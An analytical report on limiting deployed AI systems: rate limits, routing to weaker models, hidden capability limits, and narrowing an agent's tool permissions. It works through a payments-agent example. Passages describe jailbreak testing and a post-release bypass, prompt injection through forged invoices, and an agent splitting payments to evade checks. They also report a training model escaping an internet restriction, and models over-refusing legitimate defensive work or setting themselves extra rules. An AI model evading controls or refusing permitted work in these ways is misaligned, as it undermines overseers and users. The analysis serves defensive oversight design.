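An ordinary token bucket won't put urgent payments first, because it handles payments in the order they arrive. The company would need a separate bucket for urgent payments, or some other way of ranking them. It would also have to check that urgent payments don't contain more than their share of the errors. The thirty staff in the earlier example also make the relationship nonlinear, since they can take over the first 3,000 payments without delay.

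In a cascade, harm falls faster than message volume. Suppose a rumour does its damage only after three rounds of forwarding, and a rate limit that lets through a fraction *f* of messages shrinks each round in proportion to *f*. The harm is then *f*³*H*. Even if the operator can't choose which messages to drop, the best cut is about 18%, and the loss is about $18,200.

A limit can also be the best option when the company needs time to investigate. Suppose the company has seen some strange payments and thinks it equally likely that the error rate is 0.2%, which costs $20,000 a day, or 1%, which costs $100,000. A shutdown costs $40,000 a day, less than the $60,000 average for full operation, but it produces no payments to examine. If the company runs the agent at 10% instead, the first day costs $42,000 on average, and the 2,000 payments should contain either about four errors or about twenty.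 From the second day, the company can run the agent fully if the error rate is 0.2% or shut it down if the rate is 1%, at an average cost of $30,000 a day.

| Policy over ten days | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Shut down throughout | $400,000 |
| Run at full volume for a day, then decide | $330,000 |
| Run at 10% for a day, then decide | $312,000 |

This works only if the small sample is enough for a diagnosis and someone really does examine it.

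### WhatsApp's forwarding caps

The messaging service WhatsApp has limited forwarding for hundreds of millions of people. In 2018, rumours about child abductors spread through the app in India and led to lynchings. The company began testing a limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was 20 worldwide and five in India (Fortune, 2019), where people forwarded more than in any other country, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*. In January 2019 the company extended the limit of five to the rest of the world. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time.

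WhatsApp says its earlier limits reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. After introducing a new limit in April 2020, it announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). Both figures come from the company and measure messages rather than harm. The second also came only three weeks after the new limit, and WhatsApp had just reported an unusual surge in forwarding at the start of the pandemic, so part of the fall may have been the end of that surge.

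Independent researchers have had to work around WhatsApp's encryption. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) collected data from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and simulated a message spreading like an infection. They compared forwarding caps of 5, 20 and 256 chats. Low caps slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but a sufficiently viral message still reached nearly everyone. With a cap of five, a message that circulated for 100 simulation steps reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached almost all of them.

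A delay can still help. About 80% of the images in the study stopped circulating within two days, so if an image spreads slowly enough, people might lose interest before it reaches many of them. Melo and colleagues also suggest switching off forwarding for a message altogether early in its spread, before most people have passed it on. The cap would give people time to apply this stronger restriction.

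The one-chat rule is much more targeted than the general cap. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) found that only about 1% of content in its Indian and Brazilian samples carried the "forwarded many times" label. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, put the share at about 1.5% in 5,953 Indian groups. A fact-checker classified a sample of these messages, and about a third were misinformation, hate speech or propaganda. Nobody classified the other 98.5%, so the ratio of harmful to useful messages removed is unknown, but it is probably far higher than for a uniform cut.

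The rule has not stopped harmful messages from spreading widely. Using data collected in 2023 and 2024, when the caps were in force, Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal ones. They did not test what would have happened without the caps. Evasion is one likely weakness. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (*Don't Break the Chain*, 2024) studied about 10 million messages in Brazilian political groups and found the limits easy to get around. Among copies of content that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the label. A user can, for instance, save a video and upload it as a new message, which restarts the count.

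### China's four-day circuit breaker

Stock exchanges use compulsory delays called circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move so that investors have time to think. On 1 January 2016 China introduced one for its whole stock market. If the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If the change reached 7%, the market closed for the day.

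The index fell by 5% at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day. Trading halted, and less than seven minutes after it resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit the first threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

Many commentators blamed the breaker itself. According to the theory of the magnet effect, investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it locks them in, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using minute-by-minute prices of index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the index. They found no magnet effect in the direction of prices or in ordinary volatility, but sudden jumps became more likely as the index approached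 the threshold.

| | Ten trading days before the rule | Four trading days with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes studied | 2,700 | 624 |
| Minutes with a price jump | 13 (0.48%) | 10 (1.60%) |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |

Jian and colleagues still found the link between jumps and distance from the threshold after controlling for volatility, recent returns and the ease of trading. They did not find it in a comparison period without the rule, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt. However, their evidence consists of ten jumps over four days in a falling market. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also conclude that the halts failed to calm the market and added to its volatility. Studies of other markets disagree about the magnet effect. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, which covers limits on how far a single share's price can move in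 a day, describes prices accelerating towards the upper limit and, more weakly, towards the lower one.

The design of the trading halts may have mattered as much as the idea of halting trading. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so when trading resumed after the first halt, a small further fall was enough to close the market for the day. US exchanges set their thresholds at 7% and 13%. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them.

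Users of an AI system could behave like the Chinese investors if they knew a cap was coming. If the payments company announced at noon that it would halve the volume from two o'clock, every department would have a reason to submit all its payments before then, including those that could wait a week. Imposing the cap first and announcing it immediately afterwards would avoid this.

### The Cruise fleet

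In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to halve its San Francisco fleet shortly after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night (Mission Local, 2023). The DMV wanted the limit to last until it had finished investigating and Cruise had made its cars safer, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

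On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The suspension, announced in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), took effect immediately and had no set length. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

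The limit on Cruise's fleet was close to a uniform cut. It could have halved the number of accidents per day, but the remaining cars ran the same software, and the October crash involved only one Cruise car. The limit did give the department time to investigate while cars were still on the road. The case is less informative about how limits affect people who depend on a system, because few people needed Cruise when San Francisco had taxis, buses and a rival robotaxi service, Waymo.

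### Queues, exemptions and switching

Judging by WhatsApp, rate limits are fairly easy to keep in place on a system that many people depend on. More than two billion people use the service, and its limits on forwarding messages were still in force years after it introduced them. Most users rarely notice the limits because they can still write to anyone they like.

Providers also rate-limit AI agents that people rely on, though mostly for commercial reasons. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, after some subscribers ran it around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. This suggests that a provider can slow down a popular agent without losing most of its customers. But Anthropic was protecting its computing capacity, and the case provides little evidence of how much harm a cap would prevent.

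A queue is tolerable for as long as the work can wait. The payments company's suppliers might accept a nine-hour delay after one day, but probably not the 65-hour delay that the same cap produces after a week. A hospital using an agent to pass on urgent test results could not accept even nine hours. A cap that is a nuisance for one user can therefore amount to a shutdown for another, so a provider has reason to exempt critical users.

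When the provider in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical restores its old cap, it also contacts critical users who are not on its approved list and helps them arrange a fallback. The cap stays for several months, until the provider has identified and restricted the people misusing the model.

Exempting some users means cutting the others more. If exempt users account for 60% of the volume and the provider wants a total cut of 25%, it has to cut the other users by 62.5%. If harm is proportional to volume, 60% of the original harm also continues. Exempt accounts also attract attackers. In a second hypothetical, in which people trick a model into producing dangerous information, the provider considers keeping approved customers connected but shuts the model down for everybody because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

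Users who can't wait may go to another provider. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to drive customers to competitors more than a targeted restriction would, but a tight cap could have a similar effect on the heaviest users, who often pay the most. Whether switching defeats the purpose of the limit depends on the fault. Suppose the payments company's cap holds back 5,000 requests a day, and it sends 4,000 of them to a rival agent that makes half as many errors. The cap avoids $5,000 of harm and the rival causes $2,000, so $3,000 of the benefit remains, and only 1,000 payments are late instead of 5,000. But if the problem is a spammer and the rival serves the spammer just as readily, the limit doesn't reduce the total amount of spam.

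## Capability reduction: a weaker model or fewer functions

Capability reduction keeps a system available to everyone but makes some or all of its work worse, whereas a rate limit reduces the amount of work without changing its quality. If few users need the ability that causes the harm, such as finding flaws in other people's software, a provider can remove it and most customers will hardly notice. But the provider first has to recognise the requests that use that ability, and it will misclassify some of them.

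### Ways to make a system less able

| Method | What users lose | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Send all requests to a weaker model | Some quality everywhere, most of it on long or difficult tasks | Switch back, if the stronger model is still running |
| Send some requests to a weaker model | Quality on the chosen subjects and on harmless requests that resemble them | Change the routing rule |
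| Block a subject | All help with that subject | Remove the block |
| Shorten the context or the reasoning | Reliability on long documents and hard problems | Restore the old setting |
| Switch off a feature | One function, such as voice or file uploads | Switch it on again, unless the provider has deleted the stored data |

OpenAI used the first method in April 2025, when it returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

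Shortening a model's context, the text it can take into account at once, can backfire by removing some of its instructions. Suppose the payments agent's instructions begin with a rule never to pay a supplier whose bank details changed this week. If the company halves the context and the software drops the oldest text first, the rule may disappear in the middle of a long task. Shortening the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer also leaves investigators less text to read afterwards.

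All five methods are settings, so engineers can undo them in minutes, though they can't undo the bad answers users received in the meantime. Infobae reports that Anthropic instead trained a limit into its Claude Fable 5.2 model, to keep it close to the weaker Opus 5.5 at research on language models. Anthropic can't lift that limit by changing a setting and would probably have to train another version.

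### Classify, route, notify, log

Sending only some requests to a weaker model takes four steps:

1. **Classify.** A classifier scores each request for how likely it is to involve a restricted subject.
2. **Route.** If the score is above a threshold, the software passes the request to the weaker model. Otherwise the stronger model answers.
3. **Notify.** The user sees which model answered and why.
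4. **Log.** The software records the decision, so that staff can look for mistakes.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic was already routing some of its requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to the company, these were requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests because it no longer trusted a narrow filter for bioweapons. These were always-on safeguards rather than interventions, but the routing works the same way in both.

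According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, the company's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus and displayed a notice. The interface that other companies' software uses blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, but developers could choose to have Opus answer instead.

Operators can easily miss such a block. IntuitionLabs notes that a refusal returns the standard web code for success, with a field that lists refusal as the reason for stopping. If the payments company's software checked only for error codes, it might mark a refused request as done. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. People who used it to test Fable had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus.

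### Harmful requests let through, legitimate ones blocked

A classifier can let a harmful request through or block a legitimate one. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 legitimate and 100 harmful requests a day:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 80 | 99 |
| Harmful requests let through | 20 | 1 |
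| Legitimate requests blocked | 500 | 4,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 14% | 2.4% |

Even the lenient classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests, because harmful ones are so rare. The strict threshold catches 19 more harmful requests but blocks another 3,500 legitimate ones, or about 184 for each additional harmful request caught. If a harmful request does $500 of damage and blocking a legitimate one costs $2, the strict threshold prevents $9,500 of damage at a cost of $7,000. It would be easy to justify for requests that could help someone make a weapon.

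Rerouting makes a wrong decision cheaper than blocking does. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. Suppose it cuts the cost of a false alarm from $2 to $0.50. At the strict threshold, that saves $6,000 a day. But the weaker model now answers the 99 harmful requests too, unless its own safeguards stop it. Rerouting is better than blocking only if those answers do less than about $60 of damage each. More generally,

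**harm prevented by rerouting = (harmful requests caught) × (damage per request with the stronger model − damage per request with the weaker one)**

If the two models are almost equally good at the dangerous task, rerouting achieves very little, however accurate the classifier is.

False alarms, like caps on prompts, affect agents more than people. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of requests at random, a 20-message conversation has a 5% chance of at least one interruption. For an agent that calls the model 400 times per task, the chance is 63%. In practice, however, false alarms cluster in work that resembles the restricted subject, so most agents may never trigger one while a security firm's agents trigger them all day.

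### What the tests of classifiers have found

Tests so far suggest that a good classifier stops casual misuse and slows down experts, but doesn't stop all of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested an earlier generation of classifiers. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on most forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but a later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

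Anthropic reported the figures for Fable 5, including those from outside testers. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known evasion techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. A programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

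Three days after the release, a bypass led the government to issue its order. The bypass doesn't strictly contradict the tests, since a method can work on some tasks without being universal. But it suggests that a thousand hours of paid searching is weak evidence about what the public will find within days of a release.

Anthropic's early data showed no rerouting in more than 95% of Fable sessions. But most customers never ask about viruses or software flaws, and biologists would have been rerouted far more often. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In August 2026 the company updated its classifiers and cut biology-related rerouting by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. Either most of the original rerouting was false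 alarms or the new classifier lets more harmful requests through, and a count of rerouted requests isn't enough to tell which.

### May a restriction be secret?

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction on work such as building the infrastructure to train large language models. Anthropic gave users no notice of this one. Goldman quotes the original system card, which called the measure "not visible to the user" and referred to "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers worse. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the measure as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the wording Goldman quotes fits Goldman's account better.

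Anthropic had described the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page document, which readers found within hours and complained about. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and withdrew the hidden version. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity requests did.

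Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The reason given in its system card is the risk of speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

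Anthropic had a serious reason for secrecy. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. If a notice appears whenever the safeguard acts, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell whether the request has succeeded. The company could therefore target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and bother fewer innocent users.

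But those innocent users had no way to protect themselves. A researcher whose request Fable refuses can ask another model or do the work by hand. If she gets a deliberately poor answer that looks normal, she may base a month of work on it. She also can't report a mistake she doesn't know about, so the provider loses one of its best sources of information about false alarms, and the claim of "very few false positives" is hard to check.

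The damage is worse in an automated process. If a provider secretly weakened the model behind the payments agent, the company would see more wrong payments. It would probably look for the fault in its own software, when it should be adding checks or moving work to its staff.

Secrecy also makes users suspicious of ordinary faults. In November 2026 Infobae reported complaints that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed part of the trouble on "excess caution", in which Claude sets itself extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. The company asked users for their session identifiers so it could check whether one of the withdrawn restrictions was involved. Arbus's explanation may well be right, but users had a reason to doubt it because of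 the hidden limits five months earlier.

A provider can keep its classifier's workings and threshold secret without misleading anyone about the quality of an answer, as long as it says when the classifier has acted. It may be justified in withholding that notice for a few days while it investigates a particular account for an attack in progress, if the notice would warn the attacker. It would need much stronger evidence about the account than a classifier's flag on one request.

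### The break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenCode

False alarms do the most damage when the blocked user is trying to stop an attack. Investigating a break-in involves reading malicious code and working out what it does, and an attacker might ask a model for the same help. CTech points out that the difference between the two uses often depends on who gives the command, which system they control and what authority they have. A classifier that receives only the text of the request can't reliably determine any of this.

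Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company installed GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own computers and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence.

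In a similar incident on 16 October, somebody broke into the Console service of OpenCode, which makes a widely used coding agent. Teams use Console to store the keys that give them access to AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the incident affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed keys for other companies' models. OpenCode linked the breach to a large distillation attack.

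Axios reported on 20 October that AI safeguards had then hindered the investigation. According to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean summary of the Axios report, OpenCode co-creator Dax Raad said that the attackers kept going for 48 hours and that OpenCode had to run its own AI agents continuously to respond. The leading models helped at first but "started refusing" when the investigators submitted code that might be malicious, as 72news.ru also reports. OpenCode later obtained access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders models with looser restrictions.

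Raad is the main source for this, and he had a break-in of his own to explain. He did not say how many requests the models refused or how much longer the attack lasted as a result, so the harm from the refusals is unknown. His account is still plausible because it matches what Hugging Face described three months earlier.

Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos argue that every refusal slows defenders down. They also think models with public weights now reason nearly as well as the best commercial ones, so defenders who accept the commercial models' restrictions get little extra ability. Cisco sells security products and may not be neutral here. But if the researchers are right, attackers can use the same public models, and restricting the best commercial ones prevents less harm than it would if they were far ahead.

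Restrictions also hinder less urgent work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes users who met warnings or refusals when trying to take apart software on their own devices. One said that OpenAI had banned him for examining Samsung televisions with its Codex tool. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that such blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing them. A security consultant in the same article had already used a public model, GLM 5.3, to investigate his gas monitor.

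### Access tiers

Providers have tried to solve the problem by checking who the user is as well as what they ask for. Anthropic gives vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes wider access and looser safeguards through its Daybreak programme, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

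| User | Anthropic's model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering cybersecurity requests | Refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Vetted defenders | Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards | Looser safeguards, through Daybreak |
| Small group of testers | No separate tier | Full cyber functions |

Tiers make a restriction more targeted, because the provider can apply a strict threshold to unvetted users and a lenient one to those it has vetted. In the worked example, if 3,000 of the 4,000 false alarms came from a few hundred security firms, vetting those firms would leave only 1,000.

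But vetting takes time, and Hugging Face and OpenCode both got special access only after they needed it. A small company may not think to apply before its first break-in. Tiers also make trusted accounts more attractive to attackers, as rate-limit exemptions do, although there is no sign that any of the keys exposed at OpenCode had special access.

### A weaker model in a process built around the stronger one

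Switching to a weaker model reduces the danger from people who misuse it, provided the weaker model is worse at the dangerous task. The switch may not help when the danger comes from the system's own mistakes, because a weaker model may make more of them.

The payments agent makes a wrong payment in 0.2% of cases. Suppose each payment takes ten steps, such as reading the invoice, matching the supplier and checking the account number, and an error in any step makes the payment wrong. The present model then errs on about 0.02% of steps. A weaker model that errs on 0.05% of steps would make a wrong payment in about 0.5% of cases and cause $50,000 of harm a day. That is $30,000 more than the faulty agent causes now, and more than a full shutdown would cost. A short test would probably miss the difference between the two models, which is only three errors in 10,000 steps.

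The gap is likely to be largest for the users who depend most on the stronger model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as built for long-running agent work, and Anthropic says Fable's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. People also design their checks around the errors they know. Clerks who have learned that the agent sometimes pays an invoice twice but never misreads an account number will look for duplicates, and may miss account numbers that the replacement misreads.

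A weaker model also does not necessarily behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests of how often its models deceive people or help with misuse, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than every earlier Claude model. Going back to Opus 4.8 would therefore change little on this measure, and going back further would worsen the result. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads, so an older model might be easier to trick with a forged invoice. An older model may also lack newer safeguards. Opus 4.6, for instance, has no classifier that blocks cyber requests.

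A weaker model makes sense if the harm requires skill. For example, the payments agent may have found a way to split large payments so that none reaches the clerk who checks big sums. A model that can't plan that far ahead is less likely to do this, and the company might accept more ordinary mistakes in exchange. With the numbers above, the switch pays for itself only if it prevents at least $30,000 of such harm a day.

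Before switching, the company can estimate how many ordinary mistakes the weaker model would make by running it on a few weeks of old requests without sending any money. At a 0.5% error rate, the weaker model would get about 100 payments wrong in 20,000 requests, compared with 40 for the present model. The rare, skilful kind of harm is much harder to test for, since the old records may not contain any examples.

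## Narrowing tool permissions

Removing a tool permission, the authority to use a particular outside resource, takes away one thing a model can do with its output without changing the model itself. If the payments agent lost its authority to send money abroad, it could still read foreign invoices as well as before, whereas a weaker model might do all of the agent's work slightly worse.

### Ability, access and permission

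Ability is what the model can work out or produce. Access is a working connection to a resource, and permission is the authority to use that resource. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish a system's capabilities from its affordances (the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (its authorisation to use those affordances).

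| Change to the payments agent | Can it write a correct payment order? | Can it reach the bank? | May it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company's rules forbid payments, but the bank credential still works | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company cancels the bank credential | Yes | No | No |
| The company installs a model that misreads invoices | No | Yes | Yes |

If a company only sets a rule against payments, its own software has to catch every forbidden payment. If it cancels the agent's bank credential, the bank refuses them all, even if that software fails. Cancelling is safer, but it may also stop the agent from checking the account balance if that requires the same credential.

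Stix and colleagues concentrate on affordances and permissions because researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. The same reasoning applies to an operator who has to act quickly. The payments company can stop its agent from paying new accounts without knowing why the agent pays the wrong ones, but it must know everything each tool can do.

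### Least privilege

According to the principle of least privilege, each part of a system should have only the authority it needs for its task. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in the 1970s for users and programs that shared a computer. For AI systems, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires a tool, considering every action the tool would make possible, and then limiting permissions to the minimum. They also warn that a more advanced future system might manipulate people into granting it more permissions.

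Least privilege is an always-on safeguard, but it determines which interventions are available later. If the payments company gave its agent one credential for everything at the bank, it may be unable to block payments to new accounts without stopping all the agent's other payments. With a separate credential for each kind of payment, it can revoke only the one for new accounts.

A company that has closely followed the principle of least privilege has fewer tools it can remove without losing useful work. If an agent has twenty tools but uses only six, the company can remove the other fourteen without disrupting the agent's work. Removing them may still be worthwhile, because a faulty agent or an attacker could start using the idle tools. Once the agent has only the six tools it needs, every further cut stops some useful work.

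### Removing payments to new accounts

Suppose the payments company examines its agent's mistakes and finds that payments to new accounts, which it has never paid before, make up 10% of requests and 80% of losses:

| | New accounts | Existing accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong payments a day | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Daily loss | $16,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
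| Expected loss per request | $8.00 | $0.22 | $1.00 |

If the company removes the AI's permission to pay new accounts, losses fall to $4,000 a day. Its thirty staff can process 3,000 requests by hand, so they can take over all 2,000 without delaying any payments. The best rate limit in the earlier example, which delayed the least urgent quarter of the payments, left losses of $17,500 a day.

For any permission that accounts for a share *h* of the harm and covers *R* requests a day, with staff who can clear *S* requests by hand,

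**daily loss = (1 − h) × $20,000 + $2 × (R − S)**

where the last term is zero if the staff can clear everything. With no staff at all, the 2,000 payments to new accounts would all be late. That would cost $4,000 and bring the daily loss to $8,000, which is still $12,000 less than doing nothing. This restriction would therefore remain worthwhile after the company had lost its fallback, unlike a random cut of the same size.

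The $4,000 figure assumes the staff make no mistakes, but new accounts are probably harder for people too. If the staff got 0.5% of these payments wrong, they would make ten mistakes a day and the total loss would be $9,000. The benefit would disappear only if they erred as often as the agent does on new accounts, 1.6% of the time.

### When nobody knows where the harm comes from

Now suppose the company knows that it loses $20,000 a day but not which payments cause the loss. The agent has ten permissions, each covering a tenth of the requests. If the company removes one at random, it avoids a tenth of the harm on average, saving $2,000 a day instead of $16,000. Without staff to take over the work, $4,000 of delays would exceed that saving.

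If wrong payments come to light by the end of the day, the company can search for their source. Suppose one permission still causes 80% of the harm and the other nine share the rest equally. The table keeps the flat charge for late payments and assumes the staff make no mistakes.

| Policy over ten days | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Remove the right permission at once | $40,000 |
| Remove a different permission each day until losses fall | $110,000 |
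| Remove all ten, then restore one each day and withdraw the bad one when it shows up | $179,000 |
| Leave the agent alone | $200,000 |
| Shut the agent down | $340,000 |

Removing one permission at a time costs the company less here because the staff can handle the extra work after each removal and nothing is late. It would be the wrong approach if a single bad action could ruin the company, since the dangerous permission would stay active for four or five days on average. Removing all the permissions first avoids that risk only until the company restores the dangerous one, so the company would need to examine each permission before restoring it rather than wait for losses.

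A few known errors may make the search unnecessary. If the company has traced only five wrong payments and four went to new accounts, it has good reason to look there first. If new accounts were no riskier than others, four or more of the five would go to new accounts in about one sample in 2,200. But this calculation assumes the five are typical of all wrong payments, and they may not be, because a supplier who never received its money will complain, while one who was paid twice may keep quiet.

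The harm may also not come from any one tool. If the agent misreads one invoice in 500 wherever the money is going, each permission accounts for the same share of the losses, and removing any of them has the same effect as reducing the agent's work across the board.

### Narrowing during a task

A company can also remove a permission for a single task while the agent is working on it. Suppose the payments agent is processing an invoice that arrived by email, and the invoice asks for payment to an account the company has never used:

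1. The agent requests an action, here a $4,200 payment to the new account.
2. A checkpoint compares the request with the agent's current permissions. The checkpoint is ordinary software outside the model, so the agent can't talk it into agreeing.
3. The permissions allow the payment, but a second rule says that an agent that has opened an outside email may not pay new accounts. The checkpoint refuses the request and removes that permission from the set for this task.
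4. The agent receives the refusal and continues with what it may still do, such as matching the invoice to an order.
5. Later checkpoints use the smaller set. If the agent asks again with different wording, or splits the $4,200 into ten payments, they refuse.

The fifth step requires the system to keep a record of earlier events. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, criticises existing authorisation software because it usually evaluates each request separately. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may normally send data outside the company but should lose that permission once it has read something confidential in the same session.

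In Tallam's design, the "reasoning plane" makes each decision, and four other planes carry it out by controlling the network, identities, computers and data. There are seven checkpoints, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Each checkpoint offers six operations besides allowing or denying a request. The examples here apply these operations to the payments agent.

| Operation | Example |
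|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the agent where it is |
| Escalate | Send the payment to a manager |
| Narrow | Remove payments to new accounts from the agent's permissions |
| Modify | Reduce the payment from $4,200 to the $2,400 on the order |
| Defer | Wait until the supplier has confirmed its bank details |
| Rollback | Reverse a payment that has already gone out |

Narrowing an agent's tool permissions removes less functionality than pausing the agent and takes less staff time than escalating its decisions to people. It also protects against undetected prompt injection. A forged invoice may lead the model to try to pay a criminal, but the payment fails if the agent lacks permission to make it.

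Tallam tested only the core software that makes the decisions. The software limited authority correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision, so the checking itself should hardly slow an agent down. Tallam argues for its safety properties without formally proving them, and leaves testing the whole system with a live agent to future work. Tallam therefore did not measure how much harm Narrow prevents in use, or how often an agent can still finish its task afterwards.

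The design also blocks an action unless every relevant plane confirms that it has applied the decision. This is safer than letting actions through when a check fails, but if the checking software breaks down, the agent stops working too, and a company that depends on it would face an outage.

### What delays or defeats narrowing

Removing a permission from the company's rules doesn't necessarily cancel the credential that goes with it. Suppose the bank issues the agent an eight-hour credential, and just afterward the company removes the agent's permission to pay new accounts. If the agent can reach the bank without passing a checkpoint, it can keep making those payments for the full eight hours and lose about $5,300. With a fifteen-minute credential, the loss would be about $170. Tallam gives each permission its own expiry time for this reason. Users can create the same problem by granting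 a standing permission, for example by choosing "always allow" when an agent asks for consent.

Actions already in progress are harder to deal with. The company may have to recall payments that are waiting at the bank, and removing a permission at the wrong moment can itself do damage. If the agent pays an invoice but loses permission to write to the ledger before recording the payment, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid and a clerk may pay it again. For a task like this, the company could let the agent record what it has done before removing the permission.

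Even an emergency stop can take much longer than planned. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). In November, OpenAI described a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to give the instruction.

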